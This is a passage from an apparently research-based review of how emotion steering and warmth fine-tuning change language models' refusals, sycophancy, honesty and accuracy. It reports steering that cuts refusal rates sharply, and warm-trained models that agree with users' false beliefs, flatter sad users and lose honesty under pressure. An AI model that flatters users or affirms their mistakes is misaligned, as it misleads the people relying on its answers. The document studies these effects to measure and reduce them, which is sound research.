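Up to a strength of 0.20, steering lowered the model's scores by at most 1.8 points on IFEval and 1.4 points (seven problems) on MATH-500. This is the best available evidence that steering along an emotional axis can leave checkable instruction-following almost intact, although no one has yet run the same test for joy or anger. The results also support the distinction between strategy and competence, because steering changed refusal more than it changed either score.

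But the most striking changes in refusal happened at strengths where nobody tested ability. At +0.45, between 29% and 71% of outputs were broken, depending on the benchmark and direction, so some of the fall from 87% to 5% may reflect text too garbled to count as a refusal. The evidence from Qwen3-14B is cleaner because only 0.5% of its outputs were broken when its refusal rate fell from 89.5% to 67%. This was at a strength of +3, but this model needs much larger strength values. Nine random directions in Llama moved refusal by no more than 2 to 3 points.

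In Llama, the known refusal direction lies at 86.5 degrees to the plane of valence and arousal, so its cosine with the nearest direction in that plane is about 0.06. That is almost three times the 0.022 expected by chance in 4,096 dimensions, but few people would have predicted such changes in refusal from a cosine this small.

Sun and colleagues proposed that steering changes refusal through words such as "can't" and "sorry". To test this, they froze the scores of 21 words typical of refusing or complying at their values for the first word of the answer. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing 21 random words changed nothing. Refusing clearly depends on these words, but the test doesn't settle whether steering works through them. Steering towards calm at a strength of 0.10 normally raised refusals by 3.5 points, from 86.5% to 90%. With the words frozen, the same steering raised refusals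 by 18 points, from 26% to 44%. If steering acted mainly by adjusting those scores as the answer went on, freezing them should have made the effect smaller. However, the frozen scores already include the effect of steering on the first word, so the explanation may still be right.

The choice of vector matters as much as its strength. Sun and colleagues also steered with ordinary emotion vectors, and all six they tried, including joy and excitement, made the model refuse more. The arousal axis made it refuse less, even though excitement has the highest arousal rating of their 27 emotions. One possible reason is that the ordinary vectors share a component from the neutral average, which the calculation of the axes removes. A developer who wants a more excited assistant could therefore make it refuse more or less often, depending on whether they use the excitement vector or the arousal axis.

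### Warmth without flattery in Qwen and Gemma

Arousal also affects sycophancy. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, the user states a political opinion and the model answers a multiple-choice question. Without steering, Llama's choice matched the user's opinion 78% of the time. That rate fell to 61% at an arousal strength of −0.30 and rose to 84% at +0.30. Here too the model only picks an option, so a warmer or more excited style can't explain the difference.

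The link between pleasant emotions and sycophancy also appears in two larger open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, Qwen's answers are sycophantic about 20% of the time and Gemma's about 17% on prompts that contain delusions, bad business ideas, faulty code or pseudoscience. Adding the average of the vectors for "happy", "loving" and "proud" raises both rates and makes the answers warmer. Subtracting it makes Qwen harsher, as it did with Claude, but doesn't make Gemma harsher.

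The pleasant-emotion vector still increases sycophancy after projection removal takes out its overlap with people-pleasing, so a wish to please does not seem to fully explain why pleasant emotions bring flattery along. A people-pleasing vector makes both models much more sycophantic, with rates of up to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma, but it no longer does so once its overlap with the pleasant emotions is removed. Qwen's rate then ends up at about 18%, close to where it started, and its answers still sound warm.

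So steering can make these models' wording warmer without adding flattery, which is encouraging for a shop that wants friendly emails that still correct a customer's mistake. But doing so requires a steering direction that someone had to construct and test. A vector for happiness and affection, the most natural choice for a developer who wants warmth, also increases flattery.

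## Training for warmth: a change of style that lowered accuracy

Besides steering an assistant, developers can make it warmer by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights by training it further on example answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting was meant to keep every fact the same, but the retrained models gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.43 percentage points.

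The experiment used about 440,000 answers to test whether tone and accuracy are separate in a model's behaviour. It didn't measure angles between directions inside the model. Fine-tuning also differs from steering, which adds the same vector for every answer, because a fine-tuned model can learn to treat users differently, for example by agreeing more with sad ones. The result therefore doesn't refute Yong and colleagues' claim about steering, but it counts against the broader assumption that a developer can change a model's tone without retesting its accuracy.

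### Warm versions of ordinary answers

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had made public, spread evenly over six kinds of request. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in them as if they came from the user's closest friend. They told it to show empathy, reassure the user and validate the user's feelings, but to leave facts and technical details alone. They then trained each model on the new answers for two passes. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

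The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded to be about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories). The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average relative increase was much larger, at 60%, because the original models made few errors on some of the tests.

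An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes sample answers. In one, the warm GPT-4o was asked for the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part. It named the Second World War, then added that the US "played a significant role in it", so the training had evidently not erased the fact that ruled out its answer.

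Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When users wrote that they felt sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points. When users expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.24. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

When users stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, the warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals. Extra flattery explains less than half of that gap. In the analysis from the paper's earlier version, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when users stated no belief, so false beliefs added only about 3.4 points.

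The averages also hide large differences between models. The table, based on the earlier version, shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
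| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The warm model did worse in all twenty comparisons, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was wider with sad users than with plain questions in three of the five models, but narrower in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points for the rise in errors fits only some of these models and conditions.

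The shop should worry most about the last column, because complaints often combine sadness with a false belief. A customer might write, "I've had an awful week, and my kettle arrived broken. Since you refund delivery costs, I expect £46."

### Why standard benchmarks missed the loss

The same warm models did nearly as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B fell by 8.6 points, from 63.8% to 55.2%, but no other model lost more than 2.1. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the largest loss was 2.7 points. A developer who relied on these scores would have concluded that warmth training barely reduced accuracy in four of the five models.

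The multiple-choice format is part of the explanation, as with steering vectors, because picking a letter may never trigger the behaviour the model learned. The clearest case is Mistral-Small, which scored 70.5% on MMLU before and after training but lost 15 points on plain questions that it had to answer in its own words. Users expressed no emotion in those questions, so emotion can't explain the gap.

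Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, lost almost no accuracy on plain questions but 13 points when the user was sad. Even a test with realistic free-text answers would miss this if few of its questions came from sad users. If 5% did, the overall loss would be less than 1 point, and the developer would probably attribute it to noise.

GSM8K requires written reasoning, so its format is less restrictive than MMLU's, but its problems include no one to comfort and no mistaken belief to correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth training changes how models balance accuracy against other aims in open conversation and leaves their underlying abilities mostly intact. This is much the same as the distinction between strategy and competence in the cheating experiments, and GPT-4o's answer about the Second World War fits it well.

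### Cold answers, length, refusals and prompts

Retraining can damage a model regardless of the new answers' tone. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. They also tried producing warmth with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation) instead of training. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, that the earlier version reports for two of the models.

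| Model and treatment | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, cold training | +7.1 | +4.4 | +5.9 | +4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, warm prompt | +4.4 | +2.1 | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, cold training | −1.2 | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, warm prompt | −4.1 | −5.1 | −9.3 | −10.3 |

Cold training, the strongest of the controls, did little or no harm, so retraining on these conversations doesn't have to lower accuracy. But cold training also made Llama-3.1-70B more accurate than the original, perhaps because a direct answer states the fact sooner, so the gap between the warm and cold versions includes this gain as well as the harm from warmth.

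Prompting models to be warm had more mixed results. The warm prompt made Qwen2.5-32B less accurate in every condition, especially when users stated false beliefs. It made Llama-3.1-70B more accurate in three of the four conditions, although warmth training had made that model less accurate in all four. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how the developer makes the model warm, as well as on how warm it becomes.

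Answer length explains very little of the rise in errors. The warm answers were 143 characters shorter on average, and each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower, so the difference in length accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, Ibrahim and colleagues still found a rise of 6.99 points.

The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a general weakening of safety training is an unlikely cause. Except on Disinfo, the researchers excluded responses in which a model declined to answer, which may have distorted the comparison. On MedQA, the original Llama-3.1-70B declined 633 times and the warm version only 50 times. If the original mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, excluding them makes it look more accurate than it was. The smaller Llama shows the same imbalance, but Qwen2.5-32B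 and Mistral-Small declined slightly more often after warmth training, so the exclusions can't explain their drop in accuracy.

### Retraining on the original answers

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) add the missing control, a model retrained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with the original ChatGPT answers and once with warm rewrites. Each cell in the table gives the change in percentage points after training on the original answers, then the change after training on the warm ones. MASK, the source of the Disinfo questions, measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief.

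| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −2, −6 | −5, −9 | −14, −5 |
| TruthfulQA | −9, −9 | −9, −6 | −3, −2 |
| MedQA | −2, −3 | −3, −4 | −10, −9 |
| MASK honesty | −16, −8 | +32, +34 | −26, −11 |

Accuracy mostly fell even when the tone stayed the same. Training on the warm answers hurt accuracy more than training on the original ones in four of these twelve comparisons, less in seven and equally in one. Shi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is", meaning that the models got worse because the training conversations differed from the test questions.

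This is a serious objection, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result. Shi and colleagues trained for about 500 updates, compared with about 200 for Ibrahim and colleagues' open models, and at twice the learning rate, so their retraining probably did more general damage. Two of Shi and colleagues' models are also much newer than the ChatGPT answers they were trained to imitate. Cold versions of the same kind of conversation did little harm in Ibrahim and colleagues' milder training, which would be surprising if the conversations themselves were the main problem.

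The tests also differ. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and their main comparison included no sad users. Their sycophancy test had almost no room to detect an increase, because the models sided with the user 94 to 96% of the time before any training. On TriviaQA, which requires a written answer, warm training lowered the scores of two of the three models by 4 points more than training on the original answers did. Even that result is ambiguous, because answers were scored by exact match, which may have penalised chatty wording.

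Shi and colleagues' next experiment arguably supports Ibrahim and colleagues more than its abstract suggests. To reduce the mismatch between training and test questions, they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. With warm answers, scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA changed by at most 3 points, but MASK honesty fell in all three models, from 50% to 27%, 31% to 22% and 68% to 55%. When they matched the tone to the task, honesty was higher than with uniform warmth in every model (42%, 51% and 62%). Both versions used the same questions, so the mismatch can't explain this difference in honesty.

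To settle the dispute, someone would have to train the same models with identical settings on original, warm and cold answers, then test them all in free conversation with sad and mistaken users. Neither team did this. For now, it is reasonable to think that warmth caused part of the 7.43 points and that retraining may have caused some of the rest.

### Why warmth might bring errors

Ibrahim and colleagues' main hypothesis is that models learn the link between warmth and lower accuracy from people. Friends soften hard truths and tell white lies to avoid hurting each other, so in human writing a warm tone often goes with a reluctance to contradict. A model trained to sound like a close friend may learn both. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness earlier in the model's training.

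The larger drops in accuracy with sad and mistaken users fit this hypothesis, but the drops on plain questions fit it less well. Warm models also made more errors on TriviaQA, even though someone who asks which country Yves Saint Laurent was born in has no feelings at stake and no belief to defend.

The link evidently depends on later training as well as on human writing, because its strength differs between models that all learned from human writing. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 open models personas that were more or less agreeable. Agreeable personas increased sycophancy strongly in some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but much less in others, such as gpt-oss-20B.

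Another possibility is that the rewriting changed the content. GPT-4o had to validate feelings and keep every fact, and these instructions can conflict when the original answer corrects the user. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen warm rewrites. If 3% of the rewrites, or about 110, had softened a correction, a sample of 50 would still have had a 22% chance of including none.

The cold answers provide some evidence against this. According to the earlier version, the researchers made them by removing the warmth from the warm rewrites. Any fact GPT-4o dropped in the first rewrite would therefore be missing from the cold answers too, yet the cold models stayed accurate. Softened wording is harder to rule out, because the second rewrite may have removed the reassurance that weakened a correction while keeping the correction itself.

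Opening with sympathy may also lower accuracy. In an example from Ibrahim and colleagues, a warm model sympathises with a sad user and then agrees that the Earth is flat. The sympathetic opening may make agreement a more likely continuation, much as the single word "To" changed the mathematics model's accuracy. One could test this by giving the original model the warm model's first sentence and letting it finish the answer, but neither team reports doing so.

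### Warmth and sycophancy as directions

Steering experiments test more directly how models link warmth with agreement, although they don't explain the errors on plain questions. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) built a vector for each trait in Llama 2 7B and measured how steering along one affected both.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
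|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Against sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Towards warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the traits separated | 51.5% | 42.0–43.0% |

Making the model less sycophantic reduced its warmth by more than half. Making it warmer did not increase sycophancy, but that is weak evidence of independence, since sycophancy was already at 85% and warmth rose by only 4.5 points. In the last row, the researchers changed the coordinates to set each trait without moving the other. That recovered some of the warmth, but it remained well below its starting level. They suggest that the remaining loss is partly intrinsic to reducing sycophancy.

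Models can represent sycophancy in more than one way. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares a vector for agreeing with users' factual errors with one for agreeing with their opinions. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in a Gemma model and −0.11 in a Llama model. In preliminary results from four small models, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) finds that sycophancy aligned most with extraversion and hardly at all with emotionality. A warmth vector orthogonal to one kind of sycophancy in one model may therefore overlap with another kind, or with the same kind in a different model.

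### Attempts to keep both

Shi and colleagues also compared system prompts, and their results suggest that the kind of warmth matters. The "close friend" prompt, taken from Ibrahim and colleagues, tells the model to use a casual, intimate style. The "compassionate" prompt tells it to put emotional connection first. The "accuracy first" prompt allows warmth only where it doesn't affect correctness, and the plain prompt forbids emotional language. GPT-4o rated empathy from 1 to 5 in answers to a separate set of counselling questions.

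| Model and prompt | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MedQA | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain | 73.2% | 82.0% | 75.6% | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini, close friend | 62.0% | 80.9% | 73.2% | 4.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini, compassionate | 72.0% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 4.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy first | 73.0% | 85.3% | 76.6% | 3.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 66.4% | 74.3% | 55.0% | 3.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, close friend | 69.2% | 57.9% | 42.6% | 4.67 |
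| Llama-3.1-8B, compassionate | 70.2% | 67.7% | 51.6% | 4.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy first | 68.0% | 79.9% | 58.6% | 3.78 |

In both models, the compassionate prompt produced at least as much empathy as the close-friend prompt and lowered accuracy less on every test. It hardly lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at all. So the amount of empathy doesn't determine the number of errors, and the casual style may lower accuracy more than the sympathy does. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for both at once in their training data, so we can't separate the two effects in their results.

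The accuracy-first prompt protected accuracy best, but it raised empathy only about a quarter as much as the close-friend prompt did in Llama, and a sixth as much in GPT-4o-mini. *FIGS* (2026) finds a similar problem in eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. With an ordinary prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Prompting them to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but made seven of them cold significantly more often in the same conversations.

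Matching tone to task has also had some success in training. Shi and colleagues trained models to be direct about mathematics, firm when correcting users, professional about medicine and warm in emotional conversations. Llama's rate of resisting users' opinions rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, but it still agreed about nine times out of ten. The versions trained to be warm throughout, however, got the highest empathy scores in 17 of 18 comparisons. Assigning one tone to each topic also doesn't help much with a reply to a complaint, which needs both a firm correction and some sympathy.

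Rewarding empathy directly did not avoid the trade-off. In a single run on Qwen2.5-7B, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, and based the score mainly on empathy. Empathy rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while TriviaQA and MASK honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. TruthfulQA didn't change and MedQA rose slightly. The reward never compared an answer with the correct one, so it didn't directly favour accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but they haven't tested either idea.

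Testing them requires a measure that doesn't count kindness as flattery. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote human-written answers to first acknowledge the other person's view. Nearly all the rewritten answers then counted as validating or more positive on a common measure of social sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting wrong answers.

Users may not need flattery to feel that an assistant is warm. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) asked people to rate answers ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived warmth generally peaked at a middle level, where the answer validated the person but kept some balance. In conflicts between partners or friends, though, it rose again for the most sycophantic answers. For the customer who expects £46, a middle-level email might say sorry about the awful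 week and the broken kettle, confirm the £40, and explain that the shop doesn't refund delivery.

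## Removing emotion directions: tasks that depend on emotion

Some tasks have emotion in the answer itself, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, or writing a condolence letter. Tone and task content overlap by definition in these tasks, so we shouldn't expect them to be orthogonal. This makes the tasks a good check on the methods. If a measure shows no overlap here, we can't trust it when it shows none between warmth and the correct refund for a broken kettle, which is £40 in any tone.

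Khan and colleagues ran the most careful test of this kind, comparing raw and cleaned emotion vectors in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed vectors for joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust from 7,417 Reddit comments by taking each emotion's average and subtracting the mean of the other seven averages. The models then had to label tweets from the TweetEval dataset and film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Because the answer is a single word with no tone of its own, the experiment tests how models read emotion, not how they express it.

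### A small cosine that hides a large overlap

The experiment measures the angle between a content direction and an emotion direction, which is the kind of evidence Yong and colleagues' claim needs. Khan and colleagues used a sentiment direction for content, computed as the difference between the average activations for positive and negative texts, and a valence vector for emotion, computed as the average of the four pleasant emotion vectors minus the average of the four unpleasant ones. They also measured coverage, the share of the sentiment direction's squared length that lies in the space spanned by all eight emotion vectors. The square root of coverage, in the last column, is the cosine between the sentiment direction and the closest direction in that space.

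| Model and texts | Cosine with raw valence vector | Cosine with cleaned valence vector | Coverage by raw emotion vectors | Cosine with closest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.041 | 0.599 | 49.5% | 0.70 |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.232 | 0.551 | 40.9% | 0.64 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.076 | 0.717 | 59.4% | 0.77 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.166 | 0.664 | 57.4% | 0.76 |

Pleasant emotion and positive sentiment are not approximately orthogonal, even though the cosine of 0.041 in the first row is close to 0.033, the typical chance value for the smaller model's 896 dimensions. A different combination of the same eight vectors gives a direction whose cosine with the sentiment direction is 0.70. Random spaces with as many dimensions as those vectors span cover only about 1% of the sentiment direction.

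The likely cause is one dominant direction, which accounts for more than 99% of the variance between neutral texts in both models. If the valence vector includes even a little of this direction, that component outweighs the rest. Suppose the sentiment direction is (0, 1) and the valence vector is (10, 1). Their cosine is only 0.10. Removing the first coordinate, as the neutral-text clean-up would, reduces the valence vector to (0, 1) and raises the cosine to 1.

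We can tell that the cleaned figure is more sensible because we know that valence and sentiment are related. Nobody knows whether warmth and refunds are related, so a researcher who reports a near-zero cosine between them should also show that the same warmth vector overlaps with something it would be expected to overlap with.

These cosines help explain why the cleaned valence vector, but not the raw one, had a larger effect than every random direction when Khan and colleagues steered the models. In the 3B model, at 5% of the activation's length, the raw vector moved the log odds of "positive" over "negative" for tweets by 0.28, less than the 0.59 from the strongest random direction. The cleaned vector moved them by 1.21, which more than triples the odds, and the sentiment direction moved them by 1.31.

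Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, compares a valence direction with content less related to emotion. The direction passes the check just described, because in Llama-3-8B it ranks a random positive film-review sentence above a random negative one 77% of the time. Its average absolute cosine with the directions for about 100 concepts defined by word pairs was 0.038. That is two or three times what random pairs of directions would give in models of this size, but still small.

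This is probably the closest thing to direct geometric support for Yong and colleagues. However, the concept directions came from Park and colleagues' causal inner product, which tends to make almost everything look orthogonal. Concepts that differ by a single word are also very different from a whole task.

### Removing the same amount, not the same number of dimensions

A simple classifier that saw only a tweet's scores on the eight raw emotion vectors labelled 88.66% of tweets correctly in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger. With the full activations, accuracy was only about three points higher. The emotion vectors therefore carry most of the information needed for the task, but the model may not use it when it answers. To find out, Khan and colleagues applied projection removal to the activations themselves while the model read each text:

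h′ = h − βQQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the emotion space, so QQᵀh is the part of the activation h inside that space. β is the fraction of that part to remove, so β = 1 removes all of it. The eight vectors span only seven dimensions because they add up to zero.

Full removal lowered accuracy on tweets from 87.2% to 77.8% in the smaller model and from 87.5% to 77.8% in the larger. Removing random seven-dimensional spaces lowered it by less than a percentage point, but the comparison is unfair because those removals changed the activations less. In the smaller model, a random seven-dimensional space contains about 7/896, or 0.8%, of the squared length of an activation, while the emotion space contained 4.7%. In the larger model, the figures were 0.35% and 8.1%. By this measure, removing the emotion space disturbed the activations about 6 times as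 much in the smaller model and 23 times as much in the larger, which could by itself explain some of the drop in accuracy.

For each text, Khan and colleagues therefore matched the disturbance by removing a random space, measuring the change in squared length, and searching for the β at which removing part of the emotion space caused an equal change. They repeated this with 50 random spaces per model. The change in squared length grows with β², so the average figures imply a β of about √(0.77/4.66), or 0.41, in the smaller model and 0.21 in the larger. At these values, the matched test leaves most of the emotional component in place.

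The excess loss in the table is the drop in accuracy from removing the raw emotion space minus the drop from removing a random space, in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Loss from full removal | Excess loss, matched | 95% interval for excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 9.33 | 2.39 | 1.21 to 3.67 |
| 3B, tweets | 9.67 | 1.10 | 0.22 to 2.05 |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 1.50 | 0.66 | −0.10 to 1.49 |
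| 3B, film reviews | 4.17 | 0.57 | 0.12 to 1.09 |

Each test used 600 texts, so the excess losses on tweets amount to about 14 tweets in the smaller model and 7 in the larger. After a correction for eight comparisons, the results for tweets remained statistically significant in both models, but neither result for film reviews did. The larger model's result on tweets is borderline because its stricter interval includes zero. Khan and colleagues call all of these analyses exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the sample of tweets.

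I would expect the true importance of the emotion space to lie between the two columns of losses.

The matched test removes only part of the emotion, so it understates how much the sentiment task depends on it. Full removal overstates that dependence because it disturbs the model more than the control does. Even in the matched test, removing random spaces may disturb the model too little for a fair comparison, because real activations hardly vary along most random directions. The experiment also includes no unrelated task, such as arithmetic, so the loss may not be specific to sentiment.

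Radwan reports much larger accuracy losses on film reviews after removing a single valence direction, though from every layer instead of one. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. But these figures measure the accuracy of a classifier trained on unaltered activations and applied to the altered ones, not the accuracy of the models' own answers. In Qwen3-8B, the classifier did no better than guessing after the removal. If removal shifts every activation the same way, such a classifier can give every sentence the same label even though the activations still encode sentiment. Radwan also did not match the three random directions per model for how much their removal changed the activations.

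Removing emotion neurons can appear to improve emotion recognition. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the neurons most selective for emotion in Llama-3.1-8B to zero, and recognition accuracy rose for five of the six emotions they tested. They then designed a method that masks more strongly whenever accuracy fails to fall, and accuracy fell for all six. They didn't apply the same procedure to random neurons, so their comparison can't show that the drop depended on which neurons they chose.

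### Faces, gender and danger

Removing emotion directions also impairs a model's ability to name the emotions in photographs of faces. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), Xing, Liu and colleagues computed vectors for six emotions in Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images and text. They then removed the five-dimensional space these vectors span while the model processed each image. Accuracy fell from 0.993 to 0.814 on one set of photographs and from 0.986 to 0.781 on another. Removing random five-dimensional spaces instead left accuracy at 0.988 or above.

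These controls match the number of dimensions removed but not the size of the disturbance, so some of the gap may come from size. The model also still labelled about four in five faces correctly, compared with one in seven expected from guessing among the seven labels. Much of the information it uses must therefore lie outside the removed space.

The same study included an unrelated task in its steering experiments, but the removal experiments had none. Adding emotion vectors changed the model's answer about the emotion on 47% of images and its answer about the person's gender on 2%. This is good evidence that emotion and gender are separate in the model's behaviour, at a steering strength that clearly affected the model.

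A third question, whether the image was safe or dangerous, also didn't mention emotion. Adding the anger vector still multiplied the odds of "dangerous" over "safe" by about 4 on one set of photographs and 13 on the other. So you can't tell from a task's wording whether it depends on emotion. If a shop used its assistant to sort complaints by urgency, that task would probably behave more like the danger question than the gender question.

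### Good and bad news in four tones

Even emotional content can stay the same when the tone changes. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o describe 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, each with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o wrote each version in four tones: formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained. The researchers computed a direction for each tone in a Llama model, removed its overlap with the sentiment direction, and used what remained to steer the model as it wrote new sentences.

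GPT-4o judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone than a control in 92.8% of comparisons, and 150 of 152 steered sentences kept the good or bad outcome. The steering vector was about three quarters as long as the activation, so weak steering can't explain why the outcomes stayed the same. But the prompt stated the outcome, so later layers could also have gotten it from there. Du and colleagues also didn't steer with the overlap left in the tone vectors, so we can't tell whether removing it helped.

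Inside the models, tone and sentiment were less separate. One shared sentiment direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of a typical difference between good and bad versions. Part of the remainder varied with tone, consistently enough that a simple classifier could identify the tone of new texts better than chance. The models therefore represent the difference between good and bad news partly differently in formal and casual texts.

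### A condolence letter

Keeping the same outcome isn't always enough, because some tasks also require expressing emotion. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to write to Sam, whose mother Ruth has died. The letter should express sympathy, offer ten days' leave and say that the team will cover Sam's work.

| Steering | Letter | Facts correct? | Request met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "I am so sorry that your mother, Ruth, has died. Please take ten days' leave. The team will cover your work." | Yes | Yes |
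| Towards joy | "What a wonderful life Ruth had! Enjoy your ten days' leave. The team is thrilled to cover your work!" | Yes | No |
| Away from warmth | "Following the death of your mother, Ruth, you have ten days' leave. The team will cover your work." | Yes | No |

A program that checked the name, the leave and the length would pass all three letters, but the manager could send only the first. The kettle email would still meet the request if it lost the same warmth, because the shop asked only for a sum, a date and a word limit. So whether a vector leaves task content unchanged depends on the request as well as the vector.

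EmoVec's counselling test is more like the letter than the email, because comforting the client is part of a counsellor's job. Greater emotional richness may therefore mean better counselling, so the test is a poor way to check whether tone and task are independent.

A good condolence letter also has to show that the writer understands what the loss means to Sam. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, steered three models towards sharing a person's feelings and, separately, towards showing understanding of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vector for shared feeling raised a classifier's score for shared feeling by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, about a quarter of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The gains in Llama and Gemma were much smaller.

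In Qwen and Llama, the same vector lowered the score for understanding. In a letter to Sam, that loss would outweigh the gain. But the score is unreliable. Given 16 pairs of equally warm replies, the classifier couldn't consistently tell which reply in each pair showed more understanding.

Removal separated understanding from shared feeling more clearly in Gemma-2-9b. Removing the direction for understanding at every layer lowered the understanding score from 0.31 to 0.11, compared with removing random directions, while the score for shared feeling stayed near its maximum. The replies also became a third shorter, but the drop in the understanding score remained after Jisun adjusted for length. A letter from that model might sound just as sad but contain less about Ruth. It is unclear whether Sam would notice, because six volunteers who compared replies did little better than chance even on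 pairs written to differ in warmth.
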